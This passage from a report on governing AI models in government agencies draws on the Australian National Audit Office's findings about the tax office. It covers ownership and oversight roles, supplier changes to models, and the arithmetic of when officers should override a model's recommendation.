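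Most of the 43 models estimate the risk that a taxpayer's claims are wrong, or how tax agents influence their clients' tax affairs. The tax office told the auditors that none of the models makes a fully automated decision. But 13 trigger some automatic action, and seven of those select cases for compliance work.

Two of the office's enterprise risks covered AI, because both concerned data and analytics. The office rated both above tolerance.

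| | Maximising the value of data and analytics | Misuse of data and analytics |
|---|---|---|
| Risk level | High | Medium |
| Target level | Medium | Low |
| Number of controls | 9 | 17 |
| Overall rating of controls | Partially effective | Partially effective |
| The control specific to AI | Carrying out five projects in the AI strategy | Ethics assessments of models |
| Rating of that control | None, for lack of evidence | None, for lack of evidence |

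The misuse risk concerns harm to taxpayers. The office could not rate this risk's AI control, ethics assessments of models, because the assessments were still being piloted. By August 2024 it had completed them for only two of the 43 models. The office had itself concluded that AI was the riskiest of its data and analytics activities, especially for misuse, partly because AI had so few controls. An executive who saw "17 controls, partially effective" could easily have missed that the only control aimed at AI had barely started.

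The office planned to treat both risks by carrying out its data and AI strategies. For the value risk, the register gave a completion date of 31 December 2024, while the treatment plan gave 31 December 2027. When ANAO asked which was right, the office replied that it expected both risks to be within tolerance by the end of its next data strategy, planned for 2029. The review of the misuse risk, due in February 2024, took place ten months late.

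The office told the auditors that, below these two entries, the enterprise register held no business-level risks related to AI. It said that projects might manage such risks themselves, but it did not identify any. It also had no defined process for assessing the risk of each model, so the "medium" rating for misuse can't have come from adding up the risks of individual models. The office did identify its staff's use of generative AI as a business risk, but a risk assessment it started in September 2023 was still unfinished in July 2024.

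The office also had a broader data ethics assessment for any data activity. Of the 43 models, 32 (74%) had no completed assessment, though the requirement dates from January 2022 and covers only new or significantly changed activities. Of the 22 models introduced after that date, 12 had no assessment. The office said only two of the 21 older models had changed significantly, and neither had an assessment. By that count, 14 models lacked a required assessment. The auditors thought the count of two changed models was inconsistent with the office's guidance, which treats data updates as significant changes.

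The auditors found that the office did not regularly monitor the 14 recent models. It had developed technical performance measures for one. Ten others used unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labelled examples, and the office said that measures for these were difficult to develop. It had not tracked any of the 14 for fairness or for effects on staff hours or revenue. All of them had been running for less than a year, which was too soon for a full evaluation, but the office could already have been monitoring them.

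The office did measure the results of some older models. For two that pick out doubtful claims for work expenses, it reported "strike rates" of 97.86% and 99.60%, meaning officers adjusted at least one claim in nearly every case they closed. These rates cover only the cases the models selected, so they don't measure how many bad claims the models missed. The strike rate would also rise if officers tended to defer to the model. The regular reports also left out the baseline from before the office used the models, so readers couldn't tell how much the models had helped.

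The office shared both enterprise risks with other agencies that receive its data or analysis. Its guidance calls for joint oversight of shared risks, but the auditors found that it had not arranged any.

The tax office was probably not unusual. By June 2024, 56 federal bodies had told ANAO that they had adopted AI. Of these, 36 had internal policies on its use, and only 15 had policies on assurance.

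### What the tax office has done since

The ATO (2025) accepted all seven audit recommendations on the day of publication, including one to add AI controls to the misuse risk. By then it had created a data and analytics governance committee, appointed its chief data officer as the official accountable for AI, and completed an ethics assessment for the models that check work expenses.

In its corporate plan of August 2025, the ATO added "including the use of AI" to its description of the misuse risk and said it was "establishing explicit AI controls". The plan doesn't include risk ratings, so an outsider can't tell whether the risk is now within tolerance. The other data risk, on getting value from data, is not among the twelve risks in the plan.

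Progress on the AI policy has been slower. The office first expected to finish it in 2024, then by December 2025. In a public statement updated on 27 February 2026, the ATO said that it would "soon release" a standalone AI policy and that its existing data and IT policies already broadly applied to AI. *Australian Taxation Office*, an ANU Cybernetics page that tracks changes to the statement, shows the same promise in the 1 May 2026 version. In *Speech to Australian Government Data Summit*, however, the chief data officer, Watson (2026), described an AI policy that limits staff to approved tools and requires human oversight. Watson also said that executives had chosen seven priority uses of AI to avoid scattered experiments across the office. Executives can follow seven uses individually, but the list leaves out the older models, including those that already select cases.

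The office planned to finish its register of models and its system for monitoring their performance by December 2026. In June 2024 it had reported that a shortage of skilled staff and money was affecting the project, and it has not said in any of these later documents whether it will meet the date. ANAO's *Australian Taxation Office*, which sets out the auditors' view of the office's risks for 2026–27, still lists weaknesses in how the office designs, deploys and monitors AI models. It doesn't mention any new tests, so it may be repeating the 2025 findings.

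### Whether to extend the framework or build a separate one

Agencies disagree about whether AI belongs in the existing risk framework. In its 2024 policy, the Australian government told agencies to integrate AI into their existing frameworks. But an internal review at the tax office in April 2024 concluded that AI "requires a more distinct approach", because managing its risks takes specialist knowledge.

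Supporters of extending the framework argue that leaders already use it. At the tax office, the executive committee and the risk committee each discussed AI five times in two years. But ANAO found that nobody had agreed what information these committees should receive, and that the owner of the two risks got no structured, regular reports. Putting AI in the register brought it to the executives' attention but gave them little information about the models.

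Supporters also claim clear ownership as an advantage. Both enterprise risks had a named owner and manager, and owners for controls and treatments, as the office's rules required. The auditors still recommended that the office define who was accountable for each model. An agency has to assign ownership of its models separately, because ownership in the register doesn't automatically extend to them.

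Using one framework for all risks spares an agency a second register, with its own scale, that executives would have to reconcile with the first. If "high" meant one thing for AI and another for everything else, the ratings would be useless for deciding where to spend money. But a single framework removes less duplication than it might seem to. The tax office already had separate assessments for ethics, privacy, security and project risk, and it would still have needed most of them after extending its framework to AI.

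When a model informs 200,000 similar decisions a year, an agency can estimate its error rate from a sample far more precisely than it can estimate the chance of a cyberattack or a recession, both of which already appear in risk registers. The case for separate arrangements starts from the claim that nobody knows how likely AI failures are, which is mostly wrong for a model like this. The claim is more persuasive for new kinds of failure, for AI agents that carry out long chains of actions, and for models whose output has no known right answer. But a separate framework would have just as little evidence to draw on. At the tax office, the AI control on the misuse risk had no rating because the assessments were still in a pilot, and a different register would not have changed that.

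Critics of existing frameworks also say that they record harm to people as harm to the agency's reputation. In the tax office's plan, the entry on unlawful or unethical conduct by staff lists damage to reputation and public trust as the consequence and does not mention the people such conduct might hurt. But the misuse entry lists "adverse impacts on individuals" first, ahead of lost revenue and lost trust. An ordinary register can therefore record harm to people, but one rating then has to cover all three consequences. If a model wrongly reduced 2,400 payments, it might save money and attract no press coverage, and averaging the consequences could produce a low rating despite the harm. A separate line for harm to people, with its own tolerance, would solve this without a new framework.

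The most serious objection is that ratings hide rare, severe events. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance each year that a faulty update stops payments to 100,000 people for a fortnight. On average, this harms 2,000 people a year, fewer than the 2,400 in the earlier example. On many grids both would be rated "medium", one as rare but severe and the other as frequent but moderate. Yet they need different preparations, because better training data would reduce the everyday errors, while a faulty update requires a tested way to reverse it and a stock of emergency payments. The objection is correct, but it applies to grids in general. Australia's AI impact assessment tool also uses one, so a separate AI framework can have the same flaw. An agency can address it by giving each severe scenario its own entry and rating the consequence without averaging it over the years.

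The tax office also had a largely separate data ethics framework, compulsory since January 2022, with its own principles, forms, advisers and review panel. The panel had not met by April 2024, and the ethics team kept a list of assessments but did not check whether staff had completed them as required. Both the general and the specialist framework failed because they produced too little evidence about individual models. This is only one agency, but its experience suggests that the choice of framework matters less than whether anyone has to test each model and report the result.

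### Mixed designs

Agencies tend to combine AI-specific governance with their existing risk processes. APS AI Tracker's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission*, which tracks changes in the financial regulator's public statement on AI, describes an AI board that approves uses and recommends ways to reduce their risks. The regulator keeps a register with an accountable owner for each use, but it handles AI incidents through its existing process for risk incidents. According to APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Ombudsman*, the workplace regulator also manages AI risks through both an AI governance framework and its existing risk procedures.

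Other departments are still developing their AI governance. APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services* reports that the department has an AI governance committee under its chief operating officer and has promised performance indicators for every AI use. Early in 2026, the department listed most of the government's mandatory requirements as "in development", with dates as late as December 2026. The environment department has a register of AI uses and a process for assessing their risks, according to ANU Cybernetics. These are the agencies' own descriptions, and nobody has yet audited them in as much detail as ANAO audited the tax office.

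A mixed design makes sense if the specialists' work feeds into the general risk process. Specialists can test a model and judge which failures are credible, which a central risk team usually can't do, but they usually need executives to compare the result with the agency's other risks. The register entry brings the specialists' findings to the executives, so a committee that approves models without sending figures to the register is running a separate framework.

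### AI risk appetite statements

Executives also need to say how much risk from AI they are willing to take. Most agencies have a general risk appetite statement, and some write one for a particular subject, such as fraud or cybersecurity. Agencies could also write one for AI models.

A general statement may be too vague for this purpose. The ATO says it is willing to accept higher risk where there is a clear opportunity to benefit and it can control the risk "to acceptable levels". ANAO considered this a sound basis for managing the two data risks. But the statement would be little help to an official who has just learned that a model is harming 2,400 people, because it doesn't define an acceptable level.

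Several agencies have published limits on AI that partly serve as statements of risk appetite, even if they don't use that term. The ATO says that a human will always make decisions that adversely affect taxpayers' rights. The Fair Work Ombudsman says that it doesn't use AI in ways that significantly affect the public without human review, and the Department of Social Services says that its uses don't involve direct interaction with the public. Watson said that the ATO shouldn't deploy anything it can't explain, defend or audit. The ATO may find that limit hard to keep, because ANAO found that it had not recorded why it chose certain weights in a model that has checked work expenses since 2016, which could reduce its ability to explain the results.

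Staff can use limits like these to rule out some uses, but not to decide how many errors to accept in the uses that remain. The benefits agency in the worked example could keep a promise that a human makes every decision and still make the wrong decision for 2,400 people a year.

A more useful statement would combine prohibitions with quantities. The benefits agency might prohibit models from stopping anyone's payment without an officer's decision. It might accept up to 1,500 wrong decisions a year from all its models together, with no more than 50 leaving a person without any income. It might also accept much higher error rates in models that only sort letters, because staff can correct those mistakes in a day. Use case owners could derive their own tolerances from these figures, and the central risk team could check that the tolerances add up to no more than the total.

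Executives should agree on these numbers before they see a model's results, and compare them with the errors that staff made before the model was introduced. If officers working alone wrongly refused 5,000 people a year, a model that reduces that to 2,400 is an improvement, and switching it off because it exceeds a limit of 500 would leave more people wrongly refused. The agency should still keep the lower limit as its target and set a date for reaching it.

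## Who owns a model and who oversees its use

Executives can decide that a benefits model should cause no more than 500 wrong decisions a year, but someone must keep it within that limit. Australia's tax office had named owners for its enterprise risks, yet the Australian National Audit Office recommended that it also define who was accountable for each model. Staff often disagree about who "owns" a model because they use the word for several duties.

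### Four duties

An agency that uses an AI model has to assign four duties:

- Answering for the outcome: explaining what the agency did with the model, and putting things right if it harmed someone.
- Running the model: supplying it with data, keeping it working and recording each change.
- Challenging the model: looking for reasons why it might be wrong or unsuitable, and getting it changed.
- Checking: finding out whether the people who answer for, run and challenge the model are doing so.

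In the benefits agency with 200,000 claims a year, the head of claims processing answers for the decisions, and a data science team runs the model. An analyst from another team challenges the model, for example by testing it on claims that fall under a new rule. Internal audit checks that the analyst carried out the tests, that the head of claims processing read the results and that the data scientists fixed the faults, but it doesn't repeat the tests.

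People who are responsible for a model need the power to change or stop it. If the head of claims processing can't switch the model off without the IT director's consent, the IT director shares responsibility for it, even if the register names only the head of claims processing. Committees can also make responsibility unclear. When twelve people approve a model, each may assume that the owner has examined it closely, while the owner assumes that the committee's approval is enough.

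The duties roughly follow the three lines model, but job titles don't always show which duty a person has. A sensible allocation for the benefits agency would be:

| Role | Main duty | What the role involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agency head | Answering | Answers to ministers and the legislature for everything the agency decides |
| Use case owner | Answering | Answers for the results of this use, and can change or stop it |
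| Technical lead | Running | Maintains the model and reports its errors |
| Front-line decision-maker | Challenging single outputs | Decides each claim, and rejects recommendations that the evidence doesn't support |
| Independent or outside reviewer | Challenging | Tests the model without having built it |
| Risk committee | Challenging | Questions whether the risk is within the agency's limits |
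| Accountable official | Checking | Makes sure every use has an owner, an assessment and a register entry |
| Internal audit | Checking | Tests whether the controls work as staff say they do |
| Audit committee | Checking | Asks managers and auditors for evidence, and reports to the agency head |
| Chief AI officer | Depends on the country | Promotes the use of AI, and in the United States also oversees its risks |

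The title "accountable official" is confusing. In Australia, this person is responsible for whether the agency follows the government's AI policy, while the use case owner is responsible for what a particular model does.

The agency also needs to settle who can make each decision. For the benefits model, with the head of claims processing as use case owner, it might agree on these rules:

| Action | Who may take it | Who must be told |
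|---|---|---|
| Approve first use | Deputy agency head, after reading the independent reviewer's report | Accountable official, claims officers and the public |
| Approve a new version | Head of claims processing, after a retest | Claims officers and the independent reviewer |
| Override one recommendation | Any claims officer, without asking permission | Nobody at the time, but the officer records a reason for the technical lead |
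| Suspend the model | Head of claims processing, or the technical lead in an emergency | Claims officers at once, and the deputy agency head and risk committee the same day |
| Restart the model | Head of claims processing, once the independent reviewer is satisfied | Everyone who heard about the suspension |
| Keep running it above tolerance | Deputy agency head, for a fixed period | Risk committee and audit committee |

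The deputy agency head approves first use because the head of claims processing has a backlog to clear and may be too keen to start. Either of two people can suspend the model, but restarting it requires a second opinion. This arrangement makes sense if officers can process claims without the model for a few days. If they can't, a suspension could delay thousands of payments, and the agency might want the deputy head to confirm it within hours.

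### What governments require

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires every Australian federal use case within the scope of the AI policy to have an accountable use case owner, named in the agency's register. The owner must have the use assessed, monitor it and repeat the assessment when necessary. Agencies have until 15 December 2026 to put these arrangements in place. The accountable official must notify the Digital Transformation Agency of each new high-risk use and explain how staff arrived at the rating, but this notice isn't meant to stop the use from going ahead.

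The standard lets an agency divide the accountable official's duties among several people or give them to the chair of a committee. An agency can also split ownership of a use case between business and technology staff, which the Digital Transformation Agency recommends considering. Splitting ownership brings in expertise, but if a model wrongly refuses claims because of old data, the business owner can blame the data and the technology owner can blame the decision to use it. An agency that splits ownership should write down which owner decides when they disagree.

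Australian agencies also had to appoint a chief AI officer by July 2026. The Department of Finance's *Chief AI Officers* (2025) describes this person as an advocate for AI who works within risk limits set by the accountable official. The department wants different people in the two roles where possible. If one person holds both, the department recommends that the agency state how it will manage the tension between them.

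Of the 106 federal bodies that had to appoint a chief AI officer, 104 met the deadline, many at the last moment, according to Information Age's *Govt agencies that missed the chief AI officer deadline* (2026). The number of appointments, including voluntary ones, rose from 56 to 113 between 15 and 29 June.

Separate appointments don't guarantee independence. The foreign affairs department told iTnews that its chief AI officer reported to its chief information officer, who was the accountable official (*Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers*, 2025). A subordinate may find it hard to challenge the accountable official's caution. The reverse arrangement would be worse, because the person responsible for safeguards would report to the person promoting AI. The federal police and the financial regulator each planned to give both roles to one executive.

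IP Australia, the federal patents agency, also gave both roles to one person, its deputy director general. It argued that appointing two officials would set promoting AI against managing its risks. This is reasonable for an agency of about 1,100 staff, since one senior person can weigh a proposal's benefits and risks together. But the arrangement leaves nobody at the same level to object if that person is too optimistic, so objections have to come from elsewhere.

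The Australian National Audit Office examined IP Australia's arrangements in 2026 and called its use of AI in patents "largely effective". A panel of legal, security, data and risk experts reviews each use and sends any it doesn't endorse back to the business area. The design is good, but the panel had endorsed risk assessments for only 13 of the 30 AI tools in use. Another five had draft assessments and 12 had none. In April 2026 the agency paused its work on older tools until it had finished an internal review. Its policy called for repeat reviews every three to 12 months, but the agency had not yet worked out how to do them.

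The auditors also found that IP Australia's policy did not define the use case owner's responsibilities or say who held the role. The policy still referred to an interim committee that had stopped operating in November 2025. The agency treated Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, as a single use case, although staff could use it for tasks as different as summarising documents and generating images, and one owner can't easily answer for them all. These gaps may have done little harm so far, because none of the agency's AI decides the outcome of an application and the panel had rated nearly all the tools it assessed as low risk.

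In the United States, the Executive Office of the President requires every agency to have a chief AI officer, who must both encourage the use of AI and oversee compliance with the rules on its risks. An existing official can take the job only if they have significant expertise in AI, whereas Australia's chief AI officers don't need to be technical experts. The American officer can waive a minimum safeguard for a high-impact use after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, and must report each waiver to the White House budget office within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid.

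Larger US agencies must also have an AI governance board. The deputy secretary or an equivalent official chairs it, and the chief AI officer is vice-chair. Its members must cover law, privacy, civil rights, cybersecurity, data and budgets, among other subjects. For each high-impact use, one named person signs to accept the risk after receiving comments from a reviewer who had no part in development. Agencies must let trained officials accept risks at the "lowest appropriate level". This speeds up decisions, but the person who signs could be a manager whose own targets depend on the model. An agency can avoid this by requiring a more senior official to sign for higher-impact uses.

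The EU's AI Act puts more emphasis on the people who oversee a system day to day. Organisations that use a high-risk system will have to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. An officer who understands the model but needs a manager's permission to disagree with its output would not have the necessary authority.

Some governments add a reviewer from outside the agency, such as the AI Review Committee in New South Wales. Australia's federal government has a similar committee, but its advice is not binding, and Poole says that an agency remains accountable after seeking it. Agencies should ask for this advice early, because a committee that first sees a model a week before launch can do little except delay it.

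### What audit committees should ask

An audit committee can't inspect every model, so it depends on asking managers good questions. In its guide of May 2026, the National Audit Office suggests questions for UK committees on subjects from strategy to staffing. Several concern ownership and oversight:

- Do senior leaders understand AI well enough to make informed decisions and challenge proposals?
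- Is it clear who is accountable for AI, including AI inside other companies' products?
- Do leaders actively assure themselves that the agency is meeting its legal, ethical and data protection duties?
- Does the agency know how it will decide to stop, expand or redesign a pilot?
- Does it have enough skilled staff of its own, and a plan to keep them?

Managers can answer "yes" to all of these questions without giving any evidence. The committee should then ask for the name of the person accountable for a particular model, the last test report that person read and what they changed as a result. CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model for UK departments from a government digital unit, includes a four-point scale for judging such answers. An answer of "We have tested this" scores one. To score four, a team has to say what the tests showed, which control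 it added, who owns that control and when it will revise it.

Poole wants audit committees to see AI proposals while they are still being developed, and calls it "absence" rather than independence when a committee gets involved only at the end. Members who help to design a project may be reluctant to criticise it later. They can reduce this risk by asking questions and seeing demonstrations but leaving approval to managers.

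### Where the rules on ownership came from

The UK began assigning owners to government models before machine learning was common in departments. In 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled the award of a major rail franchise after finding errors in its modelling. Sir Nick Macpherson, then the Treasury's top official, reviewed the quality assurance of government models and published the results in March 2013. The Ministry of Defence still publishes a list of its business-critical models and says the review encouraged all departments to do so. The review also called for each business-critical model to have a single senior responsible owner throughout its life.

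The review led to the Aqua Book, the UK government's guidance on producing reliable analysis. The government issued a new edition in July 2025, and the Government Actuary's Department's *How we wrote the AQuA Book* (2025) describes its new material on uncertainty and "black box" models. *Roles and the analytical lifecycle*, a chapter from a draft of that edition, separates the analyst, who does the work, from the assurer, who formally checks it. An approver, who may be the senior responsible owner, then confirms that the checking was adequate. One person may hold several roles on a small job but can never be both analyst and assurer.

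Macpherson's review concerned models that inform policy. A minister might use one a few times, to set a budget or choose a rail company, so approval before use offers a lot of protection. The benefits model produces 200,000 recommendations a year after its approval, and its errors may increase as rules and claimants change, so its owner must remain accountable for it after signing it off. Under the CDDO model, a change of owner is also a reason to pause a service if no handover takes place within ten working days.

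Banks developed stronger rules on challenging models because an error in a lending model can lose them a lot of money. US regulators issued guidance on managing these risks in 2011 and replaced it on 17 April 2026. The current text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed.

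A government agency will find it hard to get expertise, independence and the standing to force changes in one reviewer. The data scientists who built the benefits model have the expertise but aren't independent. A university researcher might have both, but can't make the agency change anything. The deputy agency head has the standing, but may not know what to look for. The agency could have an analyst from its central risk team test the model and report directly to the deputy head, who wouldn't approve it until the data scientists had dealt with the findings.

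Validation tests whether a model works as expected and identifies its limits. It usually takes place before first use and continues as conditions change. The Federal Reserve says that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, rather than on where in the organisation the reviewers work. Internal audit evaluates whether the bank's practices for managing model risk are rigorous and effective, without repeating the validation.

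The American guidance has limits as a template for governments. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, says it is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and doesn't set enforceable standards. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents. Since November 2026, examiners of national banks have had a separate framework for these, which suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm. By that test, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that examiners had already begun to ask banks about AI governance, suppliers and "kill switches" in routine examinations.

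A bigger difference is that the April guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A bank loses money when its model wrongly approves a loan, so it has a reason to investigate, but an agency saves money when its model wrongly refuses a benefits claim, and the claimant bears the loss. An agency that copies the banks' method should therefore count harm to claimants separately, as it should in its risk register.

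### A supplier changes the model without notice

Suppose the benefits agency rents its model from a company, which updates it without telling anyone. The model then begins to recommend refusing more claims from self-employed people. The company may have broken its contract, but the head of claims processing still answers for the refusals, because claimants deal with the agency and have no contract with the company.

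The contract should require notice of every change, and preferably let the agency stay on the old version until it has tested the new one. The CDDO model allows "no silent updates" and requires stricter responses for riskier uses. If a supplier changes a low-risk model, staff only need to notify the owner. For a high-risk use such as sorting benefit claims, they pause the affected process and retest the model. In the most critical services, the model stays off until the senior responsible owner signs off.

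A supplier may forget to report a change to the model, even if the contract requires it. The technical lead can check for unreported changes by running the same 500 old claims through the model every night. If the model always gives the same answer to the same claim, any difference shows that something has changed. An update that alters one recommendation in 200 would have about a 92% chance of affecting at least one of the 500. Generative models can give different answers to the same question, so the technical lead would have to compare the pattern of results over many claims.

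AI inside ordinary software is harder to manage because the agency may not know it is there. If a supplier adds a case-ranking feature to the agency's filing system, the manager whose staff rely on the ranking should own the feature by default, because otherwise no one will own it until something goes wrong.

### One model serves three agencies

Sharing a model saves money, but each agency may use it for a different purpose. The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to treat each use case separately, with its own accountable owner. If a tax agency hosts an identity-matching model for itself, a benefits agency and a housing agency, there should be three use case owners and a technical lead at the tax agency who runs the model for all three agencies.

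The owners' interests may conflict. Suppose the model makes a million checks a year and gets 3% of them wrong at each agency. The technical lead retrains it, with these results:

| Agency | Checks a year | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 800,000 | 24,000 | 14,400 |
| Benefits | 150,000 | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| Housing | 50,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 19,900 |

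The new version removes a third of all errors, so the technical lead has good reason to install it. But the housing agency's error rate rises from 3% to 5%, and its errors may leave people without a home. Each owner should therefore test the new version on its own cases and be able to refuse it. The tax agency could keep the old version running for the housing agency, at some extra cost. In case it can't, the three agency heads need to agree in advance who decides.

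Small agencies often depend on a larger one for technology. Australia's debt management office, the AOFM, receives its IT services from the Treasury and works within the Treasury's rules on AI, according to ANU Cybernetics. The AOFM still has its own accountable official, who can't redesign the Treasury's systems but can decide which of the available tools the office's staff use, and for what.

### The owner can't inspect the model

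The head of claims processing may have to answer for a model whose code is a trade secret, or one too complicated to understand by reading its code. Senior officials often answer for things they can't inspect themselves, such as the strength of a bridge, by relying on engineers and tests. The same approach can work for models. The Digital Transformation Agency expects use case owners to have the skills to identify risks, or access to people who do.

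US agencies that can't see a model's code or data must test it in other ways before a high-impact use. They can send it test cases and observe the outputs, or give the supplier test data and get the results back. Sending cases directly is safer, because a supplier that holds the test data could train the model on it and make the model look better than it is. The Executive Office of the President encourages agencies to check for this. The Federal Reserve similarly expects banks to validate a supplier's model even if the supplier withholds the code.

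Tests can show how often a model is wrong, but they don't show why it recommended refusing a particular claim. An officer should refuse a claim only after finding a reason in the claimant's file, which the officer can then give the claimant without relying on the model. If the model's recommendations can't be explained and the supplier won't allow independent testing, the head of claims processing has no basis for answering for the model and should decline to own it.

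### Central or business-line ownership

Agencies must decide whether a central AI team or the business area that uses a model should own it. Supporters of central ownership point out that few agencies have enough specialists to put one in every business area. A central team can also apply the same standards throughout the agency, and is under less pressure to launch a particular project. But it may not know that a three-week delay makes some claimants lose their homes, and it can't change how claims officers work. If it owns every model, business managers may also stop looking for problems they no longer have to answer for.

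The case for business-line ownership is that the head of claims processing controls the staff, the budget and the fallback process, and hears from claimants when something goes wrong. The Department of Finance sees similar advantages in placing a chief AI officer in a business area, such as a sharper focus on real-world results, but warns that the officer could lose sight of the organisation as a whole. It also warns that a chief information officer in the role might think of technology first. Business managers may lack technical skills, and their targets can tempt them to play down a model's faults.

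Ownership by the business line is usually better for accountability, because the person who has to explain a service's failures also has the power to fix it. Most arguments for central ownership support only a central team that challenges business areas' models. Such a team can lend business areas its specialists and test their models without taking over the decisions. The main exception is a tool that every part of the agency uses, such as a writing assistant. A central owner can approve it for routine tasks, but a business area that wants to use it on claims would have to register and own that use.

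### When blame falls on the front-line officer

A claims officer signs the letter refusing a benefit, so the officer is the easiest person to blame if the refusal is wrong, even when managers, developers and suppliers did more to cause the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

In the benefits agency, officers accept 2,400 wrong recommendations a year. If there are 50 officers, that is an average of 48 each, and an investigator who looked at only one officer's files might think the officer careless, while a review of all 50 would reveal a problem with the process. Each officer decides about 18 claims a day, which allows roughly 25 minutes per claim. If managers respond to the model's arrival by cutting the number of officers to 20, each will have about ten minutes per claim. Any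 extra errors that officers then miss will result largely from the managers' decision.

It is fair to hold officers responsible only for errors that they had the information, time and authority to catch. An officer who ignores a payslip in the file, for example, has made a mistake whatever the model recommended. The use case owner should answer for all other errors, including those caused by staffing levels and by targets that penalise officers for disagreeing with the model. Some managers will object that officers will approve whatever the model recommends unless they answer for their own decisions, but officers would still answer for the errors they could have caught.

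To tell these cases apart later, the agency needs to record what the officer could see, how long the officer had to decide and whether anyone discouraged overrides. Use case owners in Australia can delegate their tasks to other staff, and an agency might also shift the blame to those staff. It can guard against this by naming the use case owner in every incident report and requiring that person to explain the working conditions before anyone considers disciplining an officer.

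## When a person should override a model

Claims officers in the benefits agency can override the model's recommendation without asking permission, so they need to know when an override is justified. They add little if they never override the model, but if they do it often, they can easily make more mistakes than the model would have made alone.

### What counts as an override

A person overrides a model when they replace its output in one case with a different decision. For example, an officer overrides the model by paying a claim it recommended refusing. Pulling a file out of the 9,500 claims that a ranking model left unchecked is also an override, although staff may not think to record it as one.

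Several other actions resemble an override but need different approval. An officer seeking a second opinion asks a colleague, a doctor or another model about the case, and the original output stands unless someone then replaces it. Changing a threshold affects every case near the cut-off. If a manager lowers the score that triggers a fraud check from 0.8 to 0.7, everyone who scores in between now faces a check, so the use case owner should test and approve the change first. Suspending a model takes it out of use for all cases or a whole class of them.

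Sometimes an officer can correct the input instead of overriding the model. An officer who notices that the model used last year's income can enter the right figure and run the model again. If the recommendation changes, the officer may no longer need to override it. The officer should still report the mistake, because the same bad data may have affected other claims.

Repeated overrides can amount to a new rule that nobody approved. Suppose one officer reverses every refusal of a self-employed claimant because they believe the model handles irregular income incorrectly. The officer may be right, but self-employed people whose claims go to other officers still get refusals. The officer should tell the technical lead, so the use case owner can have the model fixed or have people decide all such claims.

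### Grounds for an override

The law sometimes requires a person's judgement, for example where an Act says that an official must "be satisfied" that someone is at risk. The Digital Transformation Agency tells Australian agencies that they generally need express legal authority to automate an administrative decision under an Act. It adds that a minister who relies on AI outputs without properly validating them may not have carried out their legal duty. Where the law requires a person's judgement, the official has to consider the matter even if the model is very accurate and the official ends up agreeing with it.

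A wrong input is a strong ground for overriding a model because an officer can prove it without knowing how the model works. For example, the software may have misread a payslip or merged the records of two people with the same name. The officer should also ask whether the mistake affected the recommendation, since a misspelt street name may have made no difference.

An officer may also have reason to override a model when the case falls outside the conditions the agency tested. A flood model built from thirty years of river records has no data on a dam failing upstream, and a benefits model tested only on single people has no known error rate for couples. The model's output might still be right, so this is a reason to decide the case without the model, not to assume the opposite of its output. Officers can act on this reason only if someone has told them what the tests covered. In 2025 the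 US National Hurricane Center and its partners tested new AI models before using any of them in operational decisions, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. An agency that does this can give its staff a list of the conditions it tested, or have the software flag cases outside them.

Officers often know relevant facts that the model lacks. For example, a claimant may say on the phone that she lost her job yesterday. A fact justifies an override only if it is both relevant and missing from the model's data. If the model already takes account of past overpayments, an officer who refuses a claim because of them is counting them twice.

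A person may need to override a model when independent evidence conflicts with its output. If a model forecasts a slow rise in the river but a camera shows water already at the top of the bank, the duty officer should rely on the camera. Evidence is independent only if it comes from a different source than the model's data. Two forecasts that use the same broken gauge may agree and both be wrong.

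The last ground for overriding a model is that acting on its output could cause severe and irreversible harm. The officer then needs to be less sure that the model is wrong before choosing the safer action, although the possible harm isn't itself evidence of an error. If refusing a claim could make someone homeless, the officer might pay it for two weeks while checking the facts. This ground doesn't help when every option could cause irreversible harm, as in a flood where frail hospital patients could die whether they are evacuated or not.

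A hunch alone is the weakest reason to override a model. Experienced staff do notice that something is wrong before they can explain why, and a hunch is a good reason to reopen the file or phone the claimant. But if the officer then finds nothing, a colleague can't check the hunch, the claimant can't answer it and the technical lead can't use it to improve the model. It may also come from a prejudice the officer isn't aware of. Most models are right much more often than they are wrong, so overriding one on a hunch helps only if the hunch is very reliable.

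### How often an override has to be right

Suppose that a share *p* of overrides correct an error, and the rest spoil a correct output. Each correction saves a loss of L1, and each spoiled output costs L2. With *N* overrides, the corrections save *N* × *p* × L1 and the spoiled outputs cost *N* × (1 − *p*) × L2. Overriding helps when the saving is larger than the cost:

*p* × L1 > (1 − *p*) × L2

This rearranges to:

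*p* > L2 / (L1 + L2)

If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, more than half of the overrides must be right.

For example, suppose a model makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 500 are wrong. Officers overturn 800 recommendations, including 300 of the wrong ones, so only 37.5% of their overrides are right. They leave 200 errors in place and create 500 new ones, which raises the total from 500 to 700.

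These officers had some ability to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones. They overturned 60% of the wrong recommendations and only about 5% of the correct ones, so they were 11 times as likely to overturn a wrong one. Their overrides still made matters worse, because correct recommendations outnumbered wrong ones by 19 to 1. At that ratio, a hunch that the model is wrong will be correct more than half the time only if it is more than 19 times as likely to occur when the model is wrong as when it is right.

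The same overrides are worthwhile if missing an error does four times as much harm as spoiling a correct output. Under the formula, only one override in five then needs to be right. If a spoiled output does 1 unit of harm, the original 500 errors do 2,000 units. After the overrides, the 200 missed errors do 800 units and the 500 spoiled outputs do 500, for a total of 1,300. Total harm therefore falls by 35%, even though the number of errors rises by 40%.

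An average can still conceal bad overrides. Suppose that officers made 250 of the 800 overrides on a documented ground, such as a wrong input, and the other 550 on a hunch:

| Reason for override | Overrides | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Share right | Net effect at 4 to 1 |
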